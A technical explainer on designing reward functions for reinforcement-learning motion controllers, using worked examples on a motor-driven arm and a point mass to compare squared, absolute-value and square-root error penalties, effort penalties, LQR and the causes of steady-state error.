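# Reward-function design for learned controllers and the limits of squared-error objectives

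## How a reward function directs a learned controller

A reward function is a formula that scores a controller at every moment, with higher numbers for better behaviour. The controller is the program that reads a machine's sensors and sets its motors. In reinforcement learning, engineers write the reward function rather than the controller's rules. The machine, or a simulation of it, tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make the total score as high as possible. The resulting controller does what the formula rewards, which may differ from what the engineers wanted.

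Many reward functions penalise the squared distance to a target, a form that comes from control theory, where it makes the mathematics easy. Doubling an error quadruples the penalty, while shrinking it to a tenth cuts the penalty to a hundredth. This sometimes causes a robot to stop slightly short of its target or move too cautiously. Similar symptoms can come from the effort penalty that most such rewards include, the lower weight that training usually gives to future rewards, or errors in the planned path or the model of the machine.

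### A motor, an arm and a set angle

The running example comes from a 2014 conference paper, Engel and Babuška's *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*. A motor turns an arm 4.2 centimetres long with a 55-gram payload. The task is to raise the arm a quarter turn, from hanging straight down to horizontal, quickly and with no remaining error. Gravity pulls the arm back the whole way, and the learning algorithm starts with no information about how strong that pull is.

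The *state* is what the controller needs to know about the arm to predict what happens next. Here, it consists of the angle φ and the angular velocity ω. The angle alone is not enough, because an arm resting at horizontal will move very differently from one swinging through horizontal. The *action* is the motor voltage, from −10 to +10 volts, which the controller chooses every 0.02 seconds. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, here an angle and an angular velocity to a voltage.

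After each action the controller receives a *reward*, a single number. Training tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards shrunk:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.97, a reward 100 steps away, or two seconds for this arm, counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value. A penalty of 1 at every step, continued indefinitely, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or about 33, so the controller's effective horizon is about two-thirds of a second. With γ at 0.99, the same penalty adds up to 100. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the discount factor is part of the objective. Changing it can change which behaviour is best, even if the reward formula stays the same.

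Engel and Babuška use an actor-critic method, which learns two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow from each state. The actor picks a voltage, with some random variation to explore, and the arm moves. The algorithm then compares the reward with the critic's estimate, corrects the critic, and shifts the actor towards voltages with a higher expected return. Their version also learns a model of the arm and uses it to work out which direction to shift the actor. Each trial lasts 100 steps, after which the arm returns to its hanging position.

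Control engineers usually talk about minimising *cost*, which is reward with its sign reversed, rather than maximising reward. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) notes that control costs customarily measure deviation from a desired state or path, while rewards in reinforcement learning may encourage or penalise many kinds of behaviour.

### The quadratic cost

The standard squared cost for one time step is

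cost = x′Qx + u′Ru

Here x lists the deviations of the state from its target, u lists the control inputs, and Q and R are matrices of weights. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product comes out as a single number. If the weights sit only on the diagonals of Q and R, the formula is a plain weighted sum. For the arm, with target angle φ_d and a target velocity of zero, it reads

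cost = q_φ(φ − φ_d)² + q_ω ω² + r u²

The weight q_φ penalizes being at the wrong angle, and q_ω penalizes movement, including movement towards the target. The weight r is the *effort penalty* for using the motor. Off-diagonal weights would penalize combinations, such as being past the target and still moving away from it.

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, since doubling all the weights doubles every policy's cost. The ratios depend on units, and Lee warns that equal weights on metres and radians do not mean the same thing. Engel and Babuška chose q_φ = 5 and q_ω = 0.1 to bring the angle and the velocity to roughly the same range, and set the effort weight to zero. The table below uses their two weights and adds an effort weight of 0.01 for illustration.

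| Moment | Angle error (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Voltage (V, size only) | Angle charge | Velocity charge | Effort charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging at rest, full voltage | 1.571 | 0 | 10 | 12.34 | 0 | 1.00 | −13.34 |
| Swinging up | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 0.36 | −11.61 |
| Holding still, just short | 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.21 |
| Holding still at the target | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 |

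In the second row, the arm is half a radian from its target, so the angle penalty is 5 × 0.5² = 1.25. The arm turns at 10 radians per second, so the velocity penalty is 0.1 × 10² = 10. The motor runs at 6 volts, which adds 0.01 × 6² = 0.36. The reward is the negative of the total, or −11.61. Most of the penalty at that moment comes from motion that the task requires.

In the last row, the arm is exactly at its target but still incurs a penalty, because holding a weight out horizontally takes a steady voltage, about 4 volts based on the arm's published parameters. This kind of effort penalty therefore sets accuracy against power use even at the target, which is why Engel and Babuška left it out. Lee's alternative penalizes only the difference between the actual input and the input that holds the arm in place. This makes the penalty zero at the target but requires knowing the holding voltage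 in advance.

Recent reward functions often build on the quadratic core. *Reinforcement Learning for Elliptical Cylinder Motion Control Tasks* (2026) weights squared angle error at 1, squared velocity at 0.1 and squared torque at 0.001, then replaces the whole penalty with a fixed reward of 1 once the angle is within 0.05 radians of its target. The reward rises to 2 within a narrower band if the speed is also below a limit. For a body at rest with no torque, moving from 0.06 to 0.04 radians off target would improve the quadratic part by only 0.002, whereas entering the wider band adds about 1. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) penalizes both the squared size of the input and its change since the last step. A steady 4-volt input incurs only the first penalty, while one that alternates between +4 and −4 volts incurs both.

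### Calculating a policy and learning one

Optimal control and reinforcement learning can minimise the same cost but find a policy in different ways. In optimal control, the engineer starts with a model, a set of equations that predict how the machine responds to each input, and calculates the policy or the sequence of inputs with the lowest total cost. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) traces this approach from Richard Bellman and Lev Pontryagin to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that a quadratic cost on a linear system leads to a simple feedback formula, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Reinforcement learning improves the policy from trials and can do so without a model supplied in advance. For the arm, that meant 200 trials of two seconds each, a little under seven minutes of motion, and Engel and Babuška repeated the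 experiment 50 times with each reward they tested. They also note that the main justification for the square in LQR is that it permits an exact solution on paper. A learning algorithm works numerically and does not get this benefit. This does not make the square a bad choice for learning, but the choice needs another justification.

### Describing the motion

Engineers commonly judge a controller by its *step response*, which is how the machine moves after the target changes suddenly. Suppose the arm's target jumps by 90 degrees. The arm passes 8.5 degrees at 0.05 seconds and 76.5 degrees at 0.20 seconds, peaks at 93.5 degrees, and settles at 85 degrees.

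*Rise time* is how long the response takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. Here the final value is 85 degrees and the rise time is 0.15 seconds. *Overshoot* is how far the response initially goes beyond its final value, here 8.5 degrees, or 10%. *Steady-state error* is the distance from the target that remains after the motion settles, here 5 degrees. Rise time and overshoot are measured relative to the final value rather than the target, so a controller can have an excellent rise time and still settle at the wrong angle.

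People tend to confuse *aggressive control* with *robust control*. Aggressive control uses most of the available actuator power to finish a task quickly, while robust control still succeeds when dynamics, delays or starting states differ from those assumed in the design.

A controller can be aggressive without being robust. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning often produces bang-bang control, which switches the actuators between their extremes, and that such policies wear out the hardware and perform worse in practice than in simulation. In the arm, for example, the motor alone can change the speed by nearly 6 radians per second within one 0.02-second step at full voltage. If the real motor responds one step later than the simulated one, a policy that switches to full braking at the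 last moment will brake too late, overshoot, switch again and possibly never settle.

A controller can also be robust without being aggressive. Engineers often train policies in simulations whose physical parameters vary at random (*domain randomisation*), so that they work across many versions of the machine. Lee cautions that very wide variation can make a policy conservative even on the standard machine. For example, an arm trained on payloads from 20 to 100 grams might approach its target slowly enough to stop in time with any of them, which is slower than necessary with 55 grams. Lee's caution is practical advice from lecture notes, not a measured result, but the mechanism is straightforward. A policy without information about its payload must choose voltages that are tolerable for every payload in the range.

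### The task, the reward and the policy

When a trained controller behaves badly, there are three separate things to examine. The *intended task* is what the designer wants the controller to do, such as move the arm to horizontal quickly and hold it there without overheating the motor. The *written reward* is the formula with its actual weights, which together with the discount factor determines what counts as a high return. The *learned policy* is whatever the algorithm had produced when training stopped.

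A *specification error* is a mismatch between the intended task and the written reward, caused by a bad weight, a missing term or a subtler mistake. If someone types a velocity weight of 10 instead of 0.1, swinging the arm up at any speed incurs a very large penalty. The best policy under that formula is sluggish, and longer training will only produce that policy more reliably.

A mismatch between the written reward and the learned policy is a training failure. For example, the reward formula may be fine, but the actor starts near zero volts and tries variations of only about a volt. Holding the arm out takes 4 volts, so nearly all of the actor's early experience is with the arm hanging close to the bottom. It may settle on a poor policy because it never encountered the better one. The result also looks like an overly cautious controller, but rewriting the reward would address the wrong problem.

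Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, observe that a reward function must both define the goal and guide the learning, and they blame this dual role for hand-written rewards that often represent the task poorly. For example, Engel and Babuška report that a large velocity weight on the arm makes the final motion slower, while a very small one slows down the learning. Adding terms to guide the learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, does not necessarily help. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping* warns that unrestricted shaping can change which policy is best, and that extra terms with a clear physical meaning do not necessarily make a reward easier to learn from.

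In the CartPole benchmark, where a cart must balance a hinged pole by moving back and forth, training was a problem even when the goal was written correctly. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compared a cost shaped by the pole's distance from its target angle with a time-optimal cost, which favours only reaching the goal area as fast as possible. The paper found no unwanted incentive in the time-optimal cost, but after five independent learning runs it advised against using that cost directly in practical applications, at least when learning from scratch. It then kept the same cost and added to the initial data a single episode from a policy already known to work. This kind of experiment is well suited to distinguishing a training problem from a badly written goal, because it changes the training but not the goal.

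Another check, which takes less work, is to compare the learned policy's return with that of a hand-tuned controller that does the intended task, even clumsily, using the written reward and discount factor and the same starting states for both. If the hand-tuned controller gets the higher return, training failed to find a better policy. The reward may still be flawed, since a third policy might score higher than both and behave worse than either. If the learned policy scores higher while doing the task worse, the objective is at fault and further training is unlikely to fix it. If the learned policy does the task well in simulation but badly on the real machine, the problem to look for is *model mismatch*, the difference between the dynamics used for training and those of the real system.

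Both the check and the diagnosis require measuring task performance separately from the return. Lee recommends tracking success, constraint violations and each component of the reward alongside the total, because a wrong sign, a poorly scaled term or a missing failure condition can produce a high return even when the controller fails the task. For the arm, this means logging the final angle in degrees as well as the score.

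## The response that a quadratic cost asks for

For a simple enough machine, an engineer can calculate the best policy under a quadratic cost without training. If that policy is slow, the cause is the cost rather than the learning algorithm. The machine in this section is a mass on a frictionless track. The command u sets its acceleration, and its state is the distance x from the target and the velocity v. The cost per second is x² + ρu², where ρ (rho) is the effort penalty.

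### Why engineers square the error

In Kalman's 1960 solution for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the best command is a weighted sum of the state variables. The weights, called *gains*, come from an equation that a computer solves before the machine moves, so the controller itself only multiplies and adds. This simplicity mattered at the time. Michael Athans, a control engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem* (1972) that engineers needed to keep real-time computation small and that many aerospace controllers had to run on analog hardware.

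A quadratic cost is also attractive because it is convex in the commands when the system is linear. Each future position is then a linear function of the commands plus a fixed term for the starting state, so the total cost is bowl-shaped and any method that keeps moving downhill reaches the single lowest point.

The third reason comes from Taylor's theorem. A smooth function is flat at its minimum, so it grows approximately quadratically nearby. Athans's design procedure starts from a motion planned by minimising a cost that is generally not quadratic. A linear model then describes small deviations from the plan, and its leading error is quadratic in the deviations. Penalising squared deviations therefore keeps the machine in the region where the linear model holds. Athans also noted that the extra cost of deviating from an optimal plan is quadratic to leading order, although the weights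 obtained this way may not have the signs that Kalman's solution requires. Both arguments concern small corrections to an existing plan, so neither justifies a squared penalty for a move of 100 metres.

Little of this carries over to reinforcement learning. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of a policy, often a neural network, and the total cost is generally not convex in those parameters. There is usually no closed-form solution either. Convexity would not be a reason to prefer the square anyway, since the absolute distance |x| is also convex.

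The Taylor argument still applies to learned controllers, because it concerns the task and not the method of solution. But it requires the designer's true cost to be smooth at the target, which it isn't if the designer cares about arrival time. The shortest possible travel time from rest grows with the square root of the distance, which is infinitely steep at zero, so no quadratic function approximates it there. Quadratic costs also have a more modest use in testing learning algorithms, because a linear problem with a quadratic cost has a known answer that engineers can check the results against.

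### The law for a point mass

Hespanha's textbook chapters *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* and Lee's notes both prove that the linear-quadratic regulator is optimal by completing the square. For the point mass the proof fits in a few lines. Take a quadratic function of the state,

V = ax² + 2bxv + cv²

and choose a, b and c so that the cost plus the rate of change of V becomes a single square:

x² + ρu² + dV/dt = ρ(u + k₁x + k₂v)²

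Since x changes at rate v and v changes at rate u, dV/dt equals 2axv + 2b(v² + xu) + 2cvu. Matching the x², xu and v² terms gives ρk₁² = 1, b = ρk₁ and 2b = ρk₂², respectively. The gains are therefore k₁ = 1/√ρ and k₂ = √(2k₁), and the remaining terms fix a and c.

Now add up both sides over time, for any motion that ends at rest at the target. The total cost equals the value of V at the start plus the accumulated square. No policy can change the starting value, and the square is never negative, so the best policy makes the square zero at every moment:

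u = −x/√ρ − √2·ρ^(−1/4)·v

The mass moves as if a spring pulled it towards the target and a damper slowed it down. The cost does not penalize velocity, but damping appears because a mass that arrives at speed overshoots the target and accumulates more cost on the other side.

Released from rest, the mass overshoots the target by 4.3% of its starting distance. After about 6·ρ^(1/4) seconds, it stays within 2% of that distance from the target. Changing ρ changes the speed of this motion but not its shape. To halve the settling time, the designer must divide ρ by 16, which quadruples the initial command.

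The settling time does not depend on the starting distance. The control law is linear, so starting twice as far away doubles the position, velocity and command at every moment without changing the timing. The largest command comes at the start and equals d/√ρ for a starting distance d.

### Starting from 100 metres and from 1 metre

Suppose the motor can accelerate the mass by at most 1 metre per second squared, and the engineer wants the law to stay within that limit when the mass starts 100 metres away. Then 100/√ρ can be at most 1, so ρ must be at least 10,000. With ρ = 10,000, the law is u = −0.01x − 0.141v.

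Starting 100 metres from the target, the mass first crosses it after 33 seconds, overshoots by 4.3 metres, and stays within 2 metres of it after about 60 seconds. The motor runs at full power only at the first instant. The speed peaks at 4.6 metres per second, and the braking command never exceeds 21% of the limit.

From 1 metre, the mass also takes about 60 seconds to settle within 2% of its starting distance, now 2 centimetres. The largest command on this trip is 0.01, or 1% of what the motor can do. (If the engineer insists on 2 centimetres in both cases, the longer trip takes about 115 seconds. That is still less than twice as long for a hundred times the distance.)

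The fastest controller accelerates at full power to the halfway point and then brakes at full power. Lee derives its travel time as 2√(d/u_max), where d is the distance and u_max is the command limit. That gives 20 seconds from 100 metres, with a top speed of 10 metres per second, and 2 seconds from 1 metre. The limit is essential because, as Kalman (1961) observed in *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, minimum-time problems generally have a solution only when the command is bounded.

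The LQR law therefore takes three times as long as necessary from 100 metres and thirty times as long from 1 metre. Calculating the cost of both motions shows which term causes the delay.

| Motion | Squared-distance cost | Effort cost at ρ = 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR law, from 100 m | 106,066 | 35,355 | 141,421 |
| Minimum time, from 100 m | 76,667 | 200,000 | 276,667 |
| LQR law, from 1 m | 10.6 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
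| Minimum time, from 1 m | 0.8 | 20,000 | 20,001 |

The minimum-time motion is better in both cases on squared distance alone, by 28% from 100 metres and by 93% from 1 metre. The effort penalty reverses the ranking. From 1 metre, running at full power for two seconds adds an effort penalty of 20,000, while arriving sooner reduces the squared-distance term by less than 10.

The penalty on effort is large here because effort depends so strongly on time. Lee works out the gentlest way to cover a fixed distance in a fixed time, measured by squared acceleration, and finds that doubling the time divides the effort by eight. A controller penalized for squared effort can nearly always lower its total penalty by slowing down, until the growing distance penalty outweighs the reduction in effort.

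### Lowering the penalty and clipping the command

An engineer who finds a one-minute settling time too slow will probably lower ρ and run the motor at its limit whenever the formula gives a value above that limit. This works up to a point. The settling times below use the same 2% criterion as before, except that the minimum-time figures measure the time to a complete stop at the target.

| Controller | Initial command from 100 m, before clipping | Settling time from 100 m | Overshoot from 100 m | Settling time from 1 m |
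|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 10,000 | 1 | 60 s | 4.3 m | 60 s |
| ρ = 625, clipped | 4 | 33 s | 3.8 m | 30 s |
| ρ = 1, clipped | 100 | about 70 s | 64 m | 6 s |
| Minimum time | 1 | 20 s | 0 m | 2 s |

With ρ at 625, the clipped law is nearly twice as fast over the long distance as the original and overshoots no further. With ρ at 1, it works very well from 1 metre but very badly from 100, where the mass swings 64 metres past the target, then about 36 metres back the other way, then 16, then 4.

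The mass overshoots because the linear law brakes too late at high speed. A mass moving at speed v needs v²/2 metres to stop at full power, but the linear law reverses the command when the remaining distance is √2·ρ^(1/4)·v, which grows only in proportion to speed. With ρ at 1, the mass reaches 12.7 metres per second and begins to brake about 18 metres from the target, although it needs 81 metres to stop.

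Lee points out that the LQR formula assumes no limits on the command, so it no longer gives the exact optimum once an actuator saturates. The wild swings at ρ = 1 therefore come from clipping the formula's output, and a policy that minimised the same cost subject to the limit would not produce them. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy trained in a simulation with a realistic motor encounters the limit in every trial and does not have to be linear.

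### Squared distance without an effort penalty

Removing the effort penalty isolates the effect of squaring the distance. Kalman warned that the problem may have no solution unless a regulator's cost depends on the command. For example, if the command to the point mass has no limit, a stronger command always gives a lower squared-distance cost, so no command is best. Limiting the command gives the problem a solution again.

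Control theorists call this version Fuller's problem. The task is to minimise a point mass's accumulated squared distance from its target, with the command limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty on effort. Chachuat (2009) poses it in *Problem Set #11 (with Solutions)* for a mass that starts 2 units from the target and moves towards it at an initial speed of 2.

The optimal controller for Fuller's problem, like a minimum-time controller, runs the motor at full power in one direction and then at full power in the other. The command drops to zero only once the mass is at rest on the target. A minimum-time controller starts braking when the remaining distance is 0.5v², exactly the stopping distance, while the optimal controller for Fuller's problem starts later, at about 0.445v².

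From rest at 100 metres, the mass therefore starts braking 47 metres from the target instead of 50. It overshoots by 5.9 metres, returns, overshoots by 34 centimetres, and so on. After the first switch, the intervals between switches shrink by a factor of about 4.1 each time, so the control switches infinitely many times before the mass comes to rest at 27 seconds. Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls*, use the name "Fuller phenomenon" for any optimal control that switches infinitely many times in a finite time.

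By the 2% criterion, the mass settles in about 23 seconds from 100 metres and 2.3 seconds from 1 metre. Its squared-distance cost from 100 metres is 76,402, only 0.35% below that of the minimum-time motion, so the two objectives produce almost the same behaviour. Minimising squared distance is slightly more aggressive, with later braking and a small overshoot, because time spent far from the target adds so much to the cost that shortening it outweighs a few metres of overshoot later.

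No real motor can switch infinitely often, and a controller that updates every 0.02 seconds would flip the command back and forth around the target. Such flipping damages hardware, which is why designers add an effort penalty. A small penalty removes the flipping near the target and hardly affects the long trip. With ρ at 1, running the motor at full power for all 27 seconds adds only 27 to a cost of more than 76,000. The policy that minimises the total cost within the motor's limit must therefore have a squared-distance cost within 0.04% of the lowest possible.

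### Where the slowness comes from

When the command limit is 1, the distance √ρ roughly marks where an effort penalty starts to affect the motion. At that distance from the target, the position term in the LQR law equals the limit. Much further out, the distance cost dominates and the best policy uses nearly full power. Closer in, the effort penalty makes the motion gentler. This gentler region extends about a metre from the target if ρ is 1 and about 100 metres if ρ is 10,000. With the larger value, the whole trip in the example takes place inside it.

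A linear law makes the problem worse because it uses one value of ρ for every distance. An engineer could match ρ to each starting distance, using 10,000 for 100 metres and 1 for 1 metre. The mass would then settle in 60 seconds and 6 seconds respectively, three times the minimum in both cases. Part of that factor of three comes from using a command that fades smoothly instead of staying at full power. If the engineer instead chooses ρ for 100 metres, the 1-metre trip takes ten times longer because the linear law applies the same penalty at every distance.

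Squaring the distance matters only in combination with the effort penalty. When the starting distance shrinks by a factor of 100, the squared distance and squared effort of the same motion both shrink by a factor of 10,000, so their balance is unchanged and the best motion takes just as long. If the designer instead penalises the absolute distance and keeps the squared effort penalty, the distance penalty becomes larger relative to the effort penalty for small errors, and the best duration becomes proportional to the fourth root of the starting distance. The 1-metre trip would then take about a third as long as the 100-metre trip, compared with a tenth as long under the minimum-time controller.

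A squared distance cost with a command limit and no effort penalty produces nearly the fastest motion possible on this machine, so the claim that squared errors cause timid control is mostly wrong here. Motion becomes slow when a designer adds a large squared effort penalty. The slowness is worst for small errors under a linear law whose gains must be low enough to stay within the motor limit when the error is large. An effort penalty cannot explain slowness in Engel and Babuška's arm, where the effort weight was zero. If a controller like that is slow, the designer should look for another cause, such as the penalty on velocity.

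### Choosing the weights

The ratio between the weights strongly affects the response, but the task usually doesn't determine it. *LQG control* (2019), a lecture from Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, states that a quadratic cost rarely follows directly from the specifications and that designers mostly have to tune it by iteration. Athans similarly reported in 1972 that designers relied on experience and repeated simulation and had no agreed method. He also noted that larger state weights make the response faster and larger effort weights make it slower.

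Most designers begin with diagonal weight matrices. Johansson recommends this starting point in *Control Theory and Practice*, a course at KTH in Stockholm, and calls the weights tuning knobs. In *Some Connections Between Modern and Classical Control Concepts*, the control engineer Arthur Bryson recommends choosing the weights by plotting how the natural frequencies and damping of the controlled machine change with them. For the point mass, such a plot would show the frequency rising as ρ falls while the damping ratio stays at 0.71.

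The best-known recipe for the initial numbers also carries Bryson's name. As Hespanha states it, Bryson's rule sets each weight to 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. For the point mass, if 100 metres is the largest acceptable error and 1 is the largest acceptable command, the cost becomes

(x/100)² + (u/1)²

Each term then equals 1 when its variable reaches its acceptable maximum. The choice of units no longer matters, because the ratio of x to its maximum is the same in metres or feet. Engel and Babuška chose the arm's weights on a similar principle.

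Multiplying this cost by 10,000 gives x² + 10,000u², the cost that produces the controller that takes a minute to move 1 metre. The rule works as intended for a mass at rest 100 metres away, which receives a command of exactly 1. But the designer must choose one representative size for the error, and a task that involves both long trips and fine positioning has no such size. If the designer enters 1 centimetre because the task requires that accuracy, ρ falls to 0.0001 and the formula gives an initial command of 10,000 from 100 metres.

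The rule also uses the maximum values only to weight errors against effort, and does not enforce them as limits. If the mass is 100 metres away and moving further off at 5 metres per second, the same law gives a command of 1.7, well over the limit. The rule does not include a desired arrival time either. The designer finds out the settling time afterwards, and for a point mass starting from rest it is about six times the square root of the ratio of the maximum error to the maximum command.

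Hespanha writes that the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of trial and error. For an LQR controller, a computer can recalculate the gains almost instantly after each change. In reinforcement learning, changing the reward weights generally means more training, so a poor first guess about the effort penalty takes far longer to correct.

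## Why small errors can persist at the target

Suppose a machine is 1 unit from its target for 10 steps and then stays 0.1 units away for the next 90. If the penalty at each step is the squared error, the first 10 steps add 10 to the total and the next 90 add only 0.9. The residual error makes up 8% of the total, although it lasts nine times as long as the large error. Its share rises to 47% if the penalty is the absolute error and to 74% if it is the square root of the absolute error. Discounting lowers all three shares because the residual error comes later.

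| Cost per step | Share from the residual error, undiscounted | Share with γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8% | 3% |
| Absolute error | 47% | 21% |
| Square root of the error | 74% | 45% |

With a squared cost, removing the residual error completely would improve the discounted total by less than 3%.

### The arm that stopped short

Engel and Babuška compared these three shapes on their motor-driven arm. They kept the same weights and changed the formula for both the angle and the velocity:

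absolute-value reward = −(5|φ − φ_d| + 0.1|ω|)

square-root reward = −(5√|φ − φ_d| + 0.1√|ω|)

For each reward, they averaged the steady-state error over the last 25 samples of each of the 50 experiments, and measured learning speed from the average return per trial. In the table, rise time is the amount of practice it took for the return to climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual improvement, and settling time is the amount it took for the return to stay within 5% of its final level.

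| Reward | Mean steady-state error | Learning rise time | Learning settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1416 | 20 s | 136 s |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | 60 s | 142 s |
| Square root | 0.2492 | none (unstable) | none (unstable) |

The paper gives no unit for these errors. If they are in radians, which it uses for angles elsewhere, they are about 8, 3 and 14 degrees. With the quadratic reward, the arm typically moved quickly to a point near its target and stopped there. With the absolute-value reward, it moved faster and ended closer, but the early part of learning took three times as long. Some of the square-root experiments ended with almost no error, while others ended in persistent oscillation or a lasting offset, so the mean error of 0.2492 does not represent a typical run. Engel and Babuška did not find out why learning with the square root was unstable.

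The new formulas also changed the velocity penalty, which complicates the comparison. When the arm is half a radian from its target and turning at 10 radians per second, the absolute-value formula raises the angle penalty from 1.25 to 2.5 but cuts the velocity penalty from 10 to 1. Some of the faster motion, and perhaps some of the accuracy, may come from the lighter velocity penalty. A reward with an absolute penalty on the angle and a squared penalty on the velocity would have separated the two effects, but the experiment did not test one.

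### Whether the best policy leaves the error

Engel and Babuška explain the offset by comparing two policies. Policy 1 slows the arm early and leaves a large steady-state error, while Policy 2 moves faster for longer and leaves almost none. Policy 1 accumulates a smaller velocity penalty at the start, so its undiscounted return is higher for nearly the whole two-second trial. In a longer trial, the penalties for its constant angle error would eventually outweigh that advantage. With discounting they never do, because later penalties shrink too quickly. They conclude that discounting and the heavy weight on large errors together give the algorithm too little incentive to find a policy that is both fast and accurate.

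Both calculations are correct, but they compare only two policies. The best policy under the reward could be a third one that slows down early, like Policy 1, and then creeps the rest of the way to the target.

Suppose the arm is at rest e radians short of its target, and take γ = 0.97 for illustration. Leaving the arm there adds 5e² at every step, for a discounted total of

5e² / (1 − 0.97) = 167e²

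Now suppose the arm instead closes 5.5% of the remaining distance at each 0.02-second step, which halves the offset about every quarter of a second. Its first speed is 0.055e / 0.02 = 2.75e radians per second, so the velocity penalty is 0.1 × (2.75e)² = 0.76e². The angle penalty at the new position is 5 × (0.945e)² = 4.47e². Each later penalty is 0.945², or 0.893, times the one before, and discounting multiplies it by a further 0.97. The total is

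5.22e² / (1 − 0.97 × 0.893) = 39e²

Correcting the offset therefore incurs less than a quarter of the penalty for leaving it. The motor also has ample power to correct it. From 0.14 radians away, the arm would need a speed of only 0.4 radians per second, far less than full voltage can add in one step. Ending the sum when the trial ends makes little difference, because with 85 steps left, the penalty for leaving the offset is still 154e².

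The result doesn't depend on γ. The next table shows the correction with the lowest total penalty for several values of γ, assuming the arm can immediately move at any slow speed.

| Discount factor | Cost of leaving the offset | Cost of the best correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500e² | 32e² |
| 0.97 | 167e² | 30e² |
| 0.9 | 50e² | 24e² |
| 0.5 | 10e² | 9.3e² |

Discounting reduces the advantage of correcting the error but cannot turn it into a disadvantage. A slow enough correction always gives a net benefit, because the gain is proportional to the correction's speed and the velocity penalty is proportional to the square of that speed. A perfect optimiser would therefore have removed the 8-degree error, so any explanation of why it persisted must include how the algorithm learned.

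### A gain that learning can miss

At an offset of 0.1416 radians, the slow correction improves the return by about 2.6, roughly a fifth of the 12.3 penalty for a single 0.02-second step in the hanging position at the start. With an offset ten times smaller, the benefit is a hundred times smaller. Under the absolute-value reward, the same correction improves the return by nearly twice the penalty for one starting step, and the benefit is only ten times smaller when the offset is ten times smaller. An algorithm that estimates returns from trials with random voltage variations will find the larger gain much more easily.

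Small errors in the policy can also keep the arm from reaching the target. If the learned policy gives 3.8 volts at the target instead of the required 4, and adds 2 volts for each radian the arm falls short, the arm comes to rest about a tenth of a radian low, where the policy's voltage balances gravity. A 5% error in the learned voltage is therefore enough to produce roughly the observed offset.

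Changing the weights doesn't alter the ratio between the penalties for large and small errors in the same variable. If the designer multiplies the angle weight by 10, the penalty for an error of 1 radian is still a hundred times the penalty for an error of 0.1 radian. Engel and Babuška add that nobody can know the right weights in advance, and they preferred to change the shape of the function.

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) tested the optimum more directly in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*. They simulated two driving tasks and minimised the same quadratic cost both with a numerical optimiser, whose solution they treat as the optimum, and with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that uses neural networks. In the first task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The following car starts with a spacing error of 5 metres and a speed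 difference of 5 metres per second. The cost gives equal weight to the squares of the spacing error, the acceleration command and the rate of change of acceleration, each divided by a nominal maximum.

The numerical optimiser left a spacing error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, while DDPG left an error of 27 centimetres. Their total costs were 9.12 and 9.24, a difference of 1.3%. In the second task, where a car moves 4 metres sideways into the next lane, DDPG stopped 2.3 centimetres from the centre line and its cost was 3.81, compared with 3.80 for the optimiser.

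The 27-centimetre offset barely affects the total because the cost function divides the spacing error by 15 metres before squaring it. The offset adds about 0.0001 per step, or 0.05 over the last 475 steps of the 600-step run. An absolute-value cost with the same weights would add about 2.9 over those steps.

This supports the view that the quadratic cost has an accurate optimum that approximate learning misses. It doesn't fully separate the effects of approximation from those of discounting, because the reported costs are undiscounted and DDPG trains on discounted ones. The calculation for the arm partly addresses this, since it includes discounting and still favours the correction.

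### Residual errors with other rewards

If imprecise learning causes much of the problem, residual errors should also appear with non-quadratic rewards. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid found such errors with a square-root reward in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022). They trained DDPG controllers for the voltage of a small power grid and the current in an electric motor, with 550 independent training runs per method and task. In the grid's steady-state test, the best standard DDPG controller had a mean root error of 0.0528, compared with 0.0276 for a conventional controller. Weber and colleagues attribute the errors to approximate policies and finite training time, and argue that reward design alone cannot eliminate them.

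Their training also produced useful controllers, so the square root does not always make learning unstable. But they first evaluated more than 12,000 samples of algorithm settings, so their success doesn't mean that the square root is easy to use.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared learned drone policies with a geometric controller, which calculates thrust and rotation from explicit equations. When both were tuned with the same reward, the learned policies recovered better from initial disturbances but kept a larger steady-state error. The position reward was e^(−distance/δ), where δ sets the tolerance. This reward levels off far from the target, but close to it the reward falls in proportion to distance, like an absolute-value penalty, so a vanishing slope at the target cannot explain the remaining error.

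A steeper reward near the target still helped. Kunapuli and colleagues halved δ every 50 million steps during training, from 0.8 to 0.1, which made the reward eight times steeper at the target. They describe this schedule as key to agile flight without a large steady-state error. Starting with a large δ gives an untrained policy a useful signal from further away.

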